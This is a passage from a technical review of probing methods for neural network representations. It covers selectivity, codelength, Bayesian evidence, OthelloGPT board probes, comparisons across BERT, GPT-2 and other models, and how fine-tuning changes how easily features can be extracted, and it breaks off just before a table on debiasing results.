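Pimentel and colleagues argue that deliberately limiting a probe is a mistake. Their reasoning starts from a bound on mutual information:

$$I(T;R)\;\ge\; H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

Here *T* is the feature, *R* is the representation, *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone sees the representation, and *H<sub>q</sub>*(*T* | *R*) is the probe's average loss. This loss is never lower than the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The lower the loss, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true information, so a researcher who wants to measure that information should use the best-performing probe, however complex it is. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy", because the probe can only learn the task from information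 in the representation.

Choosing probes by selectivity, by contrast, often means choosing weak ones. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that predict, for each word, which other word in the sentence it depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, roughly the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words, scored 89.0%, and a network with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. The bilinear probe was more selective (6.6 against 1.9), so choosing by selectivity alone would lose almost five points of accuracy, some of which may reflect structure that the bilinear probe cannot detect. Hewitt and Liang wanted probes to be both accurate and selective, but they picked the best settings by hand and gave no rule for balancing the two.

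Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, but their proof shows that researchers cannot use it to tell which representation makes a feature easier to extract. Their objection still shows that researchers who limit a probe have to justify the particular limit, because a low control score is not evidence that the probe has found everything it should.

They also propose a control that replaces the representation instead of the labels. The replacement keeps only the identity of the word, and they measure how much more information the full representation gives. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, BERT's vectors gave more information than fixed word vectors in all the languages they analysed, but at most 12% more.

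Another problem is that control accuracy does not depend on the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested three ways of reading parts of speech from the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Two were ordinary probes, a logistic regression and a two-layer network. The third was a *prefix*, 200 learned vectors placed in front of the input to steer the model into producing the label itself. They ran each method on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

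| Method | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Selectivity, trained model | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Two-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Every method did much worse on the control task's random tags when the model's weights were random, so success on that task depends on the representation as well as the probe. This is probably because the task requires recognising words, which is easier with the trained model's vectors. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can extract word identity. Comparing the selectivity of several probes on one representation is still reasonable, but a difference in selectivity between two models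 could come from either factor.

The prefix's results do not fit a single scale from weak to strong. On the trained model, it is the most accurate of the three methods and the least selective, and its low selectivity would suggest that it learns the most on its own. But on the model with random weights, it scores 13.14% on real tags, barely above the 12.58% from always giving the most common tag, which would suggest that it learns the least. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix works by modifying the model's own computation, which helps only if the model has learned something.

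### The Othello board

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games to predict which moves were legal next, without ever giving it a picture of the board. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes made many mistakes and probes with a hidden layer made few, which suggested that the network represented the board in a nonlinear way.

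A year later Neel Nanda and colleagues kept the same network but relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes could then recover the board state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained linear probes on these labels in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* and reached 99% accuracy.

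The two-bit example shows why the labels mattered. Let *t* be 1 when it is black's turn, and let *m* be 1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move. The disc is black exactly when *t* and *m* match. If the network stores *t* and *m* as separate entries, a linear probe can read "mine" directly from *m*. It can't read "black" from those entries, because "black" is their XOR with the answer reversed, but a probe with a hidden layer can. This is true even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from its ownership, and vice versa.

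Nanda and colleagues found a closely related feature that the network stores in a simpler form, but the original feature was no easier to extract. Someone who had tried only linear probes with black-and-white labels might have concluded that the network barely tracked the board. When a linear probe fails, then, the information may be absent, or the network may store it as a different, related feature.

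The accurate linear probes have some redundancy of their own. Each of the 64 squares has three possible contents, and each combination needs its own list of 512 weights, one for each entry of the network's vector, which makes 98,304 weights in all. Lee and colleagues built a probe that reuses weights across squares. It learns a vector **r**<sub>*s*</sub> for each square, a vector **f**<sub>*c*</sub> for each kind of content, and a single linear map **M** that turns the network's vector **h** into a small table. The score for content *c* on square *s* is

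$$\ell_{s,c}=\mathbf r_s^{\top}\,\mathbf M(\mathbf h)\,\mathbf f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per kind of content, the structured probe has 56,582 weights, about 58% as many as the ordinary linear probes, and it also reaches about 99%. For any square and content, its score is still a linear function of **h**, so it is a linear probe whose weights have to follow a pattern. Its success shows that the 192 separate directions share that pattern. Lee and colleagues also recovered the ordinary linear probes from the structured probe's weights.

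Using either kind of probe to edit the network's vectors changed its predicted moves almost exactly as changing the board should. The two probes are equally accurate, but one has far fewer weights to set, so accuracy is a poor measure of the effort needed to extract a feature. A shorter codelength for the smaller probe would be evidence that it also learns from fewer examples.

### Does codelength remove the dependence?

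Voita and Titov proposed codelength partly so that researchers would not have to search for a suitable probe. They tested it with ten versions of Hewitt and Liang's networks, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On ELMo's lowest layer, where the vectors do not depend on context, comparing accuracy on the real and random tags was misleading for eight of the ten. Measured by codelength, the real tags were easier for all ten.

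Codelength also varied less with the random starting point of the probe. Voita and Titov repeated the measurement from five starting points. From one, the probe was more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.48% against 97.31%), and from another it was less accurate (97.38% against 97.48%). The codelengths kept the same order each time. In their main results, the codelength is 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second, which contradicts the ranking by selectivity that put the second layer ahead. Selectivity subtracts a probe's success at memorising words, whereas memorisation shortens the codelength, because a probe that has memorised that "dog" is a noun needs fewer bits each time "dog" comes up in a later block. Nobody knows independently which layer represents parts of speech better, so we can't tell which ranking is right.

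As a further check, Voita and Titov computed codelength in a second way, the *variational code*, which charges for the probe's weights directly. The sender and receiver agree on a probability distribution α over possible weights before any labels arrive. The sender then trains a probe whose weights *w* are themselves uncertain, described by a distribution β, and the total cost is

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{w\sim\beta}\big[-\log_2 p_w(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

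The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, measured by how far β has moved from α. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the probe. Weights that do not need exact values take few bits, and training removes units that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels. On the lowest layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units ended with 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags. The two codes gave similar totals (163 and 173 kilobits for the real tags, 267 and 302 for the random ones), even though one penalizes the probe for its weights and the other for the examples it needs.

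These results support using codelength rather than accuracy, but they cover a limited range of probes and tasks. All ten probes were networks with hidden layers on top of frozen vectors. The two tasks had codelengths that differ by a factor of about 1.7, which makes them easier to rank than two real features with similar codelengths. A feature's codelength can also depend heavily on the kind of probe, as it does for XOR.

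### When the probe is the whole network

Lovering and colleagues' probe could change the model's earlier layers to put a feature in a convenient form in the final vector. A network that stores (*a*, *b*) can learn to compute their XOR, so a feature that a linear probe can't extract from the frozen model may only be slow to learn when the model is unfrozen. Their codelength therefore measures how quickly a network with certain starting weights learns a feature. This is a sensible way to predict what the network will learn in fine-tuning, when its weights also change, but it is less suited to describing what the vectors already contain.

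Lovering and colleagues used no pre-trained representation in their synthetic experiments. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the classifier was a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. The spurious feature was whether the number 2 appeared, and its labels took about 0.4 kilobits to send. They measured each intended feature in two ways. One compared sequences that had both features with sequences that had only the spurious one, and the other compared sequences that had only the intended feature with sequences that had neither. The table gives the codelengths in kilobits. Sending the 200,000 labels without a probe would take 200 kilobits.

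| Intended feature | Both features vs spurious only | Intended only vs neither |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 193.92 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242.19 | 248.68 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 397.64 | 607.46 |

The labels for the last two features took more bits to send with a probe than without one. With probes, the last feature's labels took 397.64 kilobits, or about 2 bits each, so the probes gave the correct label a geometric mean probability of about ¼, compared with ½ for guessing.

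The overfitting that Lovering and colleagues blame could easily arise with their block sizes. The first block is 0.1% of the data, or 200 sequences. These contain at most 2,000 different numbers, 4% of the vocabulary. A network can fit the labels in this block by memorising particular numbers, and then make confident mistakes on sequences full of numbers that weren't in its training data. The same features would probably appear easier to extract with a probe that made less confident predictions.

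The excess comes from the training procedure, not from the information available. Usable information is never negative, because the predictive family must contain predictors that ignore the input. When the codelength exceeds 200 kilobits, training has found neither one of those predictors nor anything better. The sender could limit the excess by spending one extra bit per block to signal whether it uses the probe or the plain code. The total could then exceed 200 kilobits by at most one bit per block, but the gap between the last two features would shrink and their order might change.

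The four features ranked in the same order with both methods of measurement, and the easiest one was easier by a factor of several hundred, so overfitting does not threaten the broad ranking. It can still change the numbers, since the codelength of the hardest feature rose by half when Lovering and colleagues switched methods. They also tried the area under the validation loss curve as a substitute for codelength and found similar overall trends, though it "sometimes produces different results in practice".

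### Choosing a probe for each representation

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, avoid fixing one probe in advance. They score each pair of a representation and a family of probes by its *Bayesian evidence*, the probability that the pair gives to the observed labels before any training:

$$p(\mathbf y\mid \mathbf x, P)=\int p(\mathbf y\mid f)\;p(f\mid \mathbf x, P)\;df$$

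Here **x** stands for the representations, **y** for the labels, *f* for a possible probe's outputs, and *P* for the family together with its prior, which assigns each member an initial plausibility. The evidence measures how well the family's members predict the labels on average. For each representation, Immer and colleagues search for the family with the highest evidence, then compare representations by their highest evidence.

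An average of this kind penalises families that are too flexible as well as those that are too rigid. Suppose ten yes-or-no labels equal the first entry of each vector. One family gives equal weight to all 1,024 possible ways of labelling the ten examples. Another gives equal weight to only two rules, "equal to the first entry" and "the opposite of the first entry". Both include a perfect probe. The flexible family gives the observed labels a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits, which is no better than having no probe. The rigid one gives them ½, or 1 bit. If the labels had followed some other rule, the rigid family would have given them probability zero and the flexible one would have scored higher.

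The evidence is also closely related to the online code. By the chain rule of probability,

$$-\log_2 p(\mathbf y\mid \mathbf x,P)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\mathbf x,P)$$

so it is an online codelength with blocks of a single label. The difference is in the predictions. An ordinary online code commits to one trained probe for each block, which is how the small early blocks can produce confident mistakes. The evidence averages over all the probes in proportion to how well they have predicted the labels so far, so after only a few examples its predictions remain close to the prior. For large families the average is hard to compute exactly, and researchers have to estimate it.

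Immer and colleagues considered linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers, with a range of penalties on large weights, over 28 tasks. For tasks about single words, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText in six languages. FastText was better at predicting tense. BERT was better at predicting grammatical case in every language except Turkish, where fastText was better on all the single-word tasks. Immer and colleagues think this is because Turkish builds words from chains of suffixes and fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words. BERT was uniformly better at labelling the grammatical relation between two words.

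The Turkish result agrees with what Pimentel and colleagues found when they used the best of 50 networks for each representation. The two results make it unlikely that fastText's lead on Turkish comes from one badly chosen probe.

The best probe family varied with the task and the representation. For word-level tasks it usually had a hidden layer, so a linear probe was not the best measure of ease there. But linear probes could also be too flexible. When Immer and colleagues trained them to predict German parts of speech from BERT's vectors, with too weak a penalty on large weights, the probes did noticeably worse on new words than on their training words. A linear probe has one weight per entry of the representation for each label, so it can easily overfit when the representation is wide.

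On two sentence-level tasks, answering yes-or-no questions and recognising entailment, the evidence favoured a linear probe for every representation. This doesn't show that the answers are linearly encoded, because the scores were hardly better than those for random vectors. The probes had probably learned little more than to give the most common answer, and a linear probe is the simplest one that can do that.

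The result still depends on the probe under this method, because someone has to choose the set of probe families and their priors. A representation that needs a kind of probe outside the set will still score badly. Giving each representation its own best probe measures how easily someone free to choose the probe could extract a feature. If the next step is to train a linear classifier on frozen vectors, a linear probe trained on the same amount of data is a more relevant test, even where the evidence is higher for a neural network.

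## How much does the answer depend on the model?

Lovering and colleagues measured the same features, on the same English sentences, in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and a small recurrent network that reads GloVe vectors. Like fastText, GloVe gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. They tested 20 pairs of an intended feature and a spurious one, and list all the codelengths in an appendix. Each intended feature is whether a sentence obeys a certain rule of grammar.

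The table below covers three of the pairs. In the first, the intended feature is whether the verb agrees in number with its subject, and the spurious one is whether it agrees with the noun just before it. In "the piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", the verb agrees with its subject, "teachers", but not with "lawyer". The other two pairs concern missing objects. "I know what you recognized" is grammatical and "I know that you recognized" is not, because the verb needs an object unless a word such as "what" stands in for it. In one of these pairs the spurious feature is the presence of certain words, and in the other it is the presence of singular nouns. Each cell gives the relative extractability, which is the spurious feature's codelength in bits divided by the intended feature's.

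| Model | Subject agreement vs nearest noun | Missing object vs certain words | Missing object vs singular nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 305 / 113 = 2.70 | 297 / 223 = 1.33 | 3,421 / 299 = 11.4 |
| RoBERTa | 16 / 12 = 1.33 | 12 / 17 = 0.71 | 45 / 14 = 3.2 |
| GPT-2 | 348 / 463 = 0.75 | 425 / 337 = 1.26 | 3,794 / 346 = 11.0 |
| T5 | 198 / 149 = 1.33 | 241 / 323 = 0.75 | 1,924 / 401 = 4.8 |
| GloVe network | 1,879 / 1,581 = 1.19 | 452 / 1,815 = 0.25 | 1,906 / 1,664 = 1.15 |

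In the first column, the intended grammatical feature is easier for every model except GPT-2. In the second, it is easier only for BERT and GPT-2, and in the last, it is easier for every model. A researcher who had measured only BERT would have concluded that the grammatical feature was easier in all three pairs.

The first reversal comes almost entirely from the intended feature. BERT and GPT-2 need similar numbers of bits for agreement with the nearest noun, but GPT-2 needs four times as many as BERT for agreement with the subject. In all seven pairs that involve subject agreement, GPT-2 needs between 3.3 and 4.6 times as many bits as BERT for the intended feature. In the other 13 pairs, it needs between 0.7 and 1.5 times as many. So GPT-2 has trouble with this one rule, at least under this procedure, rather than with grammar in general. GPT-2 processes text from left to right while BERT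 uses the words on both sides, and the two learned from different text, but we can't tell from these codelengths which difference matters.

The five models agree on which feature is easier in 12 of the 20 pairs. They mostly disagree when the codelength ratio is close to 1. In all six pairs where BERT's ratio is between 0.8 and 1.9, the order is reversed in at least one other model. This happens in only two of the other 14 pairs. A ratio of 10 in one model is therefore decent evidence about which feature is easier in another, but a ratio of 1.3 is hardly any.

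### What else changes with the model

Some of the differences between rows may have little to do with what the models learned in pre-training. Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network on each feature, so changing the model also changed the probe. They put a small neural network on top of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 but only a linear classifier on top of T5, which they say may explain why T5 needed more data than the others. T5's codelengths are all at least 85 bits, even for a spurious feature whose codelength is 12 bits for BERT. Adding this kind of overhead to both codelengths pulls their ratio towards 1, and T5's ratios span a narrower range (0.19 to 4.8) than BERT's (0.05 to 11.4).

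The GloVe network learned the intended feature in only 11 of the 20 pairs when the training data left it no spurious feature to rely on. Many of its codelengths for intended features therefore describe a network that failed to learn them, and confident mistakes probably inflated some of those codelengths.

RoBERTa's codelengths are the strangest, at 3 to 45 bits. They are 2 to 86 times shorter than BERT's, although the two models have nearly the same design. A classifier can't predict labels before it has seen some, so 3 bits for a whole set of labels suggests a different unit or a different calculation. Dividing one codelength by another would cancel a difference in units, but not necessarily a difference in calculation.

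### Two architectures on the same task

Training different designs from scratch on the same data can show what a network's design contributes. Paren did this with the parity of the bits at a hidden half of the positions in a string. One network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes in the whole string at once and passes it through a few fully connected layers. The other was a small transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT-2, which receives the string as a sequence with one bit per position.

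With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, the MLP and the transformer both reliably learned parities on strings of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, the MLP learned parities on up to 22 bits, but the transformer got worse. On 18-bit strings, the transformer's test accuracy was 54% with 2,400 examples, 76% with 8,000 and 50%, which is chance, with 80,000. Its accuracy on the 80,000 training examples was also about 50%, so it had not yet begun to learn them, let alone overfit.

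Paren then raised the number of steps in proportion to the number of examples. The transformer now reached 100% accuracy on 18-bit strings with 80,000 examples, and it learned strings of up to 20 bits with 240,000. More varied data still slowed its learning. On 22-bit strings, its training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 examples but 77% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps.

This matters for codelength, because the online code trains probes on larger and larger portions of the data and relies on later probes predicting better. If a transformer gets the same number of steps on every portion, its later probes could predict a long parity worse than its earlier ones. The feature would then look harder to extract because of the training budget.

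The ranking of the two architectures reversed when Paren made the labels noisy, so that the parity matched the label in only 60% to 90% of the training examples. The MLP often memorised the wrong labels and did badly on clean test data, while the transformer more often found the parity. Transformers are therefore less sensitive to noise than MLPs but more sensitive to length. Whether a short, unreliable feature is easier to learn than a long, reliable one can depend on the architecture.

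Paren also trained networks on data in which such features competed. One dataset contained five short parities that were right 60% of the time and one parity of up to 14 bits that was always right. When every training batch was new, the MLP used the reliable feature better than it had with 8,000 fixed examples, while the transformer often did worse. In a simpler test with two competing features, though, both networks learned to use the better one once they had at least 80,000 examples.

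The transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP. Paren did not match their sizes because "no one choice of matching is unambiguously fair": two networks with equal numbers of weights can still differ in computation, memory and running time. It instead chose sizes at which both networks succeeded on some string lengths and failed on others. The networks also had different learning rates, and only the transformer's training penalised large weights. The results therefore compare two complete set-ups and can't show that attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different positions) causes the difference.

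Paren calls a feature's ease its *availability*, a term from Hermann and colleagues (2024), who define more available features as those that models extract and use more easily. They studied how availability competes with reliability and found that networks with nonlinear hidden layers favour the more available feature more strongly than linear models do. Their definition refers to the model, but Paren uses the length of the bit string as a proxy for availability, and length is a property of the feature alone. The proxy works within each architecture, as longer parities were harder for both networks. It doesn't work across architectures, because with 80,000 examples the MLP could learn a 22-bit parity but the transformer could not.

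### The order and amount of training

Some features can be easier to extract than others even before a network is trained. Paren reports that Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied which features convolutional networks, a common design for images, learn first, and suggested that the simple features are the ones a linear probe can read most easily from the network before training. An untrained network has random weights, so its design and the input format determine much of what a linear probe can read from it.

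Training also leads a model to represent some features more strongly than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which an MLP learned to output two independent features of a string of bits. The easy feature was a linear function of the bits, and the hard one was a highly nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the units' activity and the hard one for about 5%.

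A linear classifier could extract both features there, since the network's own final step was linear, so a probe trained on enough data would be about as accurate on one as on the other. But a probe trained on few examples, or with a penalty on large weights, would probably learn the easy feature sooner, because the hard one changes the probe's input vectors so little.

Part of the gap came from which feature the network learned first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one. Making one feature more common in the training data had a similar effect to making it easier. Two networks with the same design could therefore differ in how easily a probe finds a feature if they were trained on data in a different order or in different proportions.

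The rest of the explanation is that networks can compute the same nonlinear feature in many ways. Suppose a network has to output the XOR of the earlier coin flips *a* and *b*. It might have one hidden unit for "at least one of them is 1" and another for "both are 1", and subtract the second from the first. Or it might have one unit for "only *a* is 1" and another for "only *b* is 1", and add them. Both networks are always right, but the first gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden vector, and the second does the same with (0, 0) and (1, 1).

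| Input (*a*, *b*) | XOR | Hidden vector, first network | Hidden vector, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

A probe can easily tell from the first network's hidden layer whether both flips are 1, but no probe can reliably do so from the second's. The reverse is true of whether only *a* is 1. The two networks could have the same design, training set and perfect score, and differ only in their random starting weights. Such differences are more limited for a linear feature, because the natural ways of representing it are all linear transformations of each other.

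Lampinen and colleagues report results in line with this. They trained five networks on each combination of features and compared which inputs each network represented as similar. Networks trained only on the hard feature were not particularly similar to each other. In one comparison, they were more similar to networks trained on easier features of the same inputs than to each other.

Language models also differ in how much text they were trained on. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) probed versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. About 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement on grammatical features, while probes for features of meaning were still improving slightly after 100 million. The relative ease of extracting a grammatical and a semantic feature could therefore keep shifting between those two amounts, even though probes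 for grammar had nearly stopped improving.

The same study split each codelength into two parts. The data part is the loss, in bits, that remains on the training set once the probe has trained on all of it. The model part is the rest, and represents the length of the probe's description. Only the total measures how easy a feature is to extract. The data part fell steadily as RoBERTa trained on more text. A small model part doesn't necessarily mean a better representation. It was usually smallest for a RoBERTa with random weights, because a probe could barely learn the features from that model even with all the training data, which left little to describe. The model part also didn't fall consistently on every task as the amount of text grew, so the researchers drew no conclusions about how accessible features become.

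A model might also be able to represent a grammatical feature well before it prefers that feature to a superficial one. In *Learning Which Features Matter: RoBERTa Acquires a Preference for Linguistic Generalizations (Eventually)*, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) studied how much text RoBERTa needs before its preference changes, and found that it does eventually come to prefer linguistic generalizations.

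### Which layer?

A model represents its input differently at different layers. In ELMo, for example, the codelength for parts of speech falls by more than 40% from the lowest layer to the next.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes to find out where in a model a probe does best. Their models included nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, which they tested on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. The best location was about 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and near the middle of the Llama3 and Gemma3 models. It was never the output of the last layer, where researchers usually place a probe.

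The choice of where to probe can change which model looks better. At the last layer's output, probes scored 57.6% on average for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights and 58.9% for the Llama3 model with 3 billion. At the best location in each model, they scored 61.6% and 61.3%. This second difference is small, and Odonnat and colleagues chose the best locations using test scores, so the scores there are upper bounds. Still, more than a point of Llama3's lead came from measuring both models at the last layer.

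Each layer of a transformer also computes several vectors on the way to its output, and a probe's performance depends on which one it uses. In the language models, probes usually did best on the vector just before the layer's feed-forward part (a small network applied at each position). Using that vector at 60% depth in every model gave 86% of the gain from an exhaustive search, while choosing the best layer but always using its output gave only 39%.

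For image models, the best depth also depended on the dataset. With DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, searching for the best location raised accuracy by 0.1 points on Cifar10, a standard set of small photographs, and by 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of doodles. Odonnat and colleagues found larger gains on images that differed more from the models' training images. When they added blur, noise and other distortions to test images, the stronger the distortion, the earlier the best layer was.

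These results are for whole tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, and each task may draw on many features. Single features are unlikely to behave more uniformly. A comparison between models therefore needs a rule for choosing the layer, and the rule affects what the comparison measures. Using the best layer in each model shows how easily someone who can probe any layer could find a feature. Using the last layer is closer to measuring what information would be available to a classifier attached to the end of a frozen model.

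### Why models often agree anyway

Despite their many differences, most of the models order features similarly. If we rank Lovering and colleagues' 20 pairs by relative extractability in each model, RoBERTa's ranking has a correlation of 0.93 with BERT's, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation with BERT's ranking is 0.88 for T5, 0.86 for GPT-2 and only 0.45 for the GloVe network.

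The four models that agree all learned from large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them. To do this, a model has to keep track of whatever helps prediction most often, and much of that is the same in any large collection of English. Whether a noun is plural, for example, affects the verb in many sentences. GloVe's vectors also come from large amounts of text, but each word has the same vector in every sentence. The recurrent network had to learn how words combine from the small set of labelled examples, which may be why its ranking is so different.

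Lampinen and colleagues suggest a related explanation for why AI models with different designs match recordings of brain activity about equally well. The simplest or most common features may dominate the representations of all these models, because a network will learn them whatever its training objective. If so, models should agree most on very easy features and less on harder ones that are rarer or that a network can compute in several ways.

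Some of the agreement may come from the test sentences. The templates are the same for every model, and some of the spurious features are simple, such as a certain word at the start of a sentence, which any network trained on text will quickly learn to detect. The 20 pairs also involve only three rules of grammar and a handful of spurious features, so they provide fewer than 20 independent comparisons. A correlation of 0.9 on these pairs doesn't mean that BERT and RoBERTa would agree equally well on features drawn from ordinary text.

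## What does fine-tuning do to ease of extraction?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a feature can be easier or harder to extract from the fine-tuned model than from the original, just as ease of extraction can differ between BERT and GPT-2. A network with only two features can show how training changes how easy each feature is to extract, and why the change depends on the training data.

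### Two features and two scales

Let *s* and *t* be features, each recorded as +1 or −1. The network represents an input as the vector (*as*, *bt*), where the scales *a* and *b* are weights inside the network that start at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1. The last layer is a linear readout whose weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, start at zero. Its output is *f* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*as* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*bt*, and training reduces half the average squared difference between *f* and the label *y*, which is also +1 or −1.

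Suppose that training changes only the readout, as it does for a linear probe on a frozen model. Let *u* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* and *v* = *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* be the strengths with which the output depends on *s* and *t*. Under *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they change at the rates

$$\dot u=a^2\,\mathbb E[s(y-f)],\qquad \dot v=b^2\,\mathbb E[t(y-f)]$$

A larger entry speeds up learning in two ways. It gives its readout weight a larger gradient, and it makes each unit of that weight add more to the output. The readout therefore learns *s* 100 times as fast as *t*. The output gets halfway to the label in 0.7 units of training time if *s* always matches the label and *t* is unrelated to it, and in 69 units if *s* and *t* swap roles.

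Fine-tuning changes the scales too. The gradient on *a* is proportional to *w*<sub>1</sub>, the gradient on *w*<sub>1</sub> is proportional to *a*, and both contain the same average:

$$\dot a=w_1\,\mathbb E[s(y-f)],\qquad \dot w_1=a\,\mathbb E[s(y-f)]$$

Therefore, *a*² − *w*<sub>1</sub>² never changes during training. Since *w*<sub>1</sub> starts at zero, *a*² always equals its starting value plus *w*<sub>1</sub>², so the scale grows only as the readout relies more on the feature. The same holds for *b* and *w*<sub>2</sub>.

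If *s* and *t* both always match the label, both scales grow by the same factor *k*. Training ends when the output equals the label, which requires 1.01 × *k*√(*k*² − 1) = 1, so *k* is about 1.27. If only *t* predicts the label, *w*<sub>1</sub> stays at zero and *a* stays at 1, while *b* grows until *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* = 1, at about *b* = 1.00. The output now gets halfway to the label in about 3 units of time instead of 69.

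The table shows how fast a new linear probe would learn each feature from the fine-tuned network.

| Fine-tuning data | *a* afterwards | *b* afterwards | Probe's speed on *s* relative to *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Both features match the label | 1.27 | 0.127 | 100 |
| Only *s* matches the label | 1.27 | 0.1 | 162 |
| Only *t* matches the label | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

All four rows have the same features, starting weights and kind of probe, so a measurement before fine-tuning gives 100 in every row. That result is badly wrong for the last row.

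When both features match the label, the fine-tuned network's output depends on *s* with a strength of 0.99 and on *t* with a strength of 0.01. If *t* is the intended feature, the network will fail on inputs where *s* and *t* disagree. But its representation still contains *t*, at a slightly larger scale than before. If we froze the scales and retrained only the last layer on new data in which *s* no longer correlates with the label, the readout would switch to *t*. The switch would be slow because *b* is only 0.127.

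The example leaves out some things that matter in real networks. Its scales can never shrink, because the square of each scale equals the square's starting value plus something that is never negative. Real training often includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks unused scales. Real features also share entries of the vector, so strengthening one can disturb another. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before probing would make *s* and *t* equally easy to extract from the start. In a real network, each entry usually mixes many features, so this step doesn't put all the features on the same scale.

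### When the representation hardly moves

Fine-tuning changes the scales much only if the readout needs large weights. Suppose the scales start 100 times larger, at *a* = 100 and *b* = 10, and again only *t* predicts the label. A readout weight of 0.1 is then enough to produce the right output. Such a small weight puts little gradient on *b*, which ends at 10.0005. The readout fits the data perfectly, but a new probe still learns *s* 100 times as fast as *t*, so a measurement taken before fine-tuning remains accurate afterwards.

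In *lazy* training, a network fits its data while its internal features hardly change, whereas in *rich* training it changes them to suit the task. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied a factor that moves a network from one regime to the other. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, froze the classifiers, and trained linear probes on their last layers to sort images from another dataset, CIFAR-100, into 100 categories.

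As training became richer, the probes at first did better on the new categories. Beyond a certain point they did drastically worse, although the networks kept improving on CIFAR-10, including on distorted images. Very rich training had apparently reorganised the representation around the ten original categories in a way that made the new ones harder to tell apart.

Chou and colleagues explain the drop by the shape of the cloud of vectors that each category produces. They summarise how easily a linear classifier can separate such clouds by a number, the *manifold capacity*, which is approximately

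$$\alpha\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}$$

Here *R* is the cloud's radius divided by its centre's distance from the origin, and *D* is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads. With *R* = 1 and *D* = 10, the capacity is 0.2, and halving *R* raises it to 0.5. In the very rich regime, the clouds for the new categories had larger radii in the VGG-11 architecture and more dimensions in ResNet-18.

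Measuring capacity also shows that how much a network changes is a poor guide to what it represents. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks on neuroscience tasks from different starting weights. Some started with low capacity and changed a lot, others started with high capacity and changed little, and all ended at about the same capacity.

These networks learned from scratch, and most of them processed images. It is less clear which regime describes the fine-tuning of language models. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) cites work by Malladi and colleagues (2023), who show that fine-tuning with prompts often follows the equations for lazy training. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematical reasoning and tracking one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's vectors into a large number of more interpretable features.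 Most of the shift was in a small subset of these features. In such a model, a measurement made before fine-tuning might still be right for most features but wrong for the few that the training data made useful.

### Probing the same model before and after

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a linear probe could extract word overlap from BERT at several stages. They used sets of sentence pairs, half with full word overlap, and reported compression, which rises as the codelength falls. They also tested the fine-tuned models on McCoy and colleagues' template pairs, where overlap wrongly suggests entailment. The table gives averages over five training runs for models fine-tuned on MNLI.

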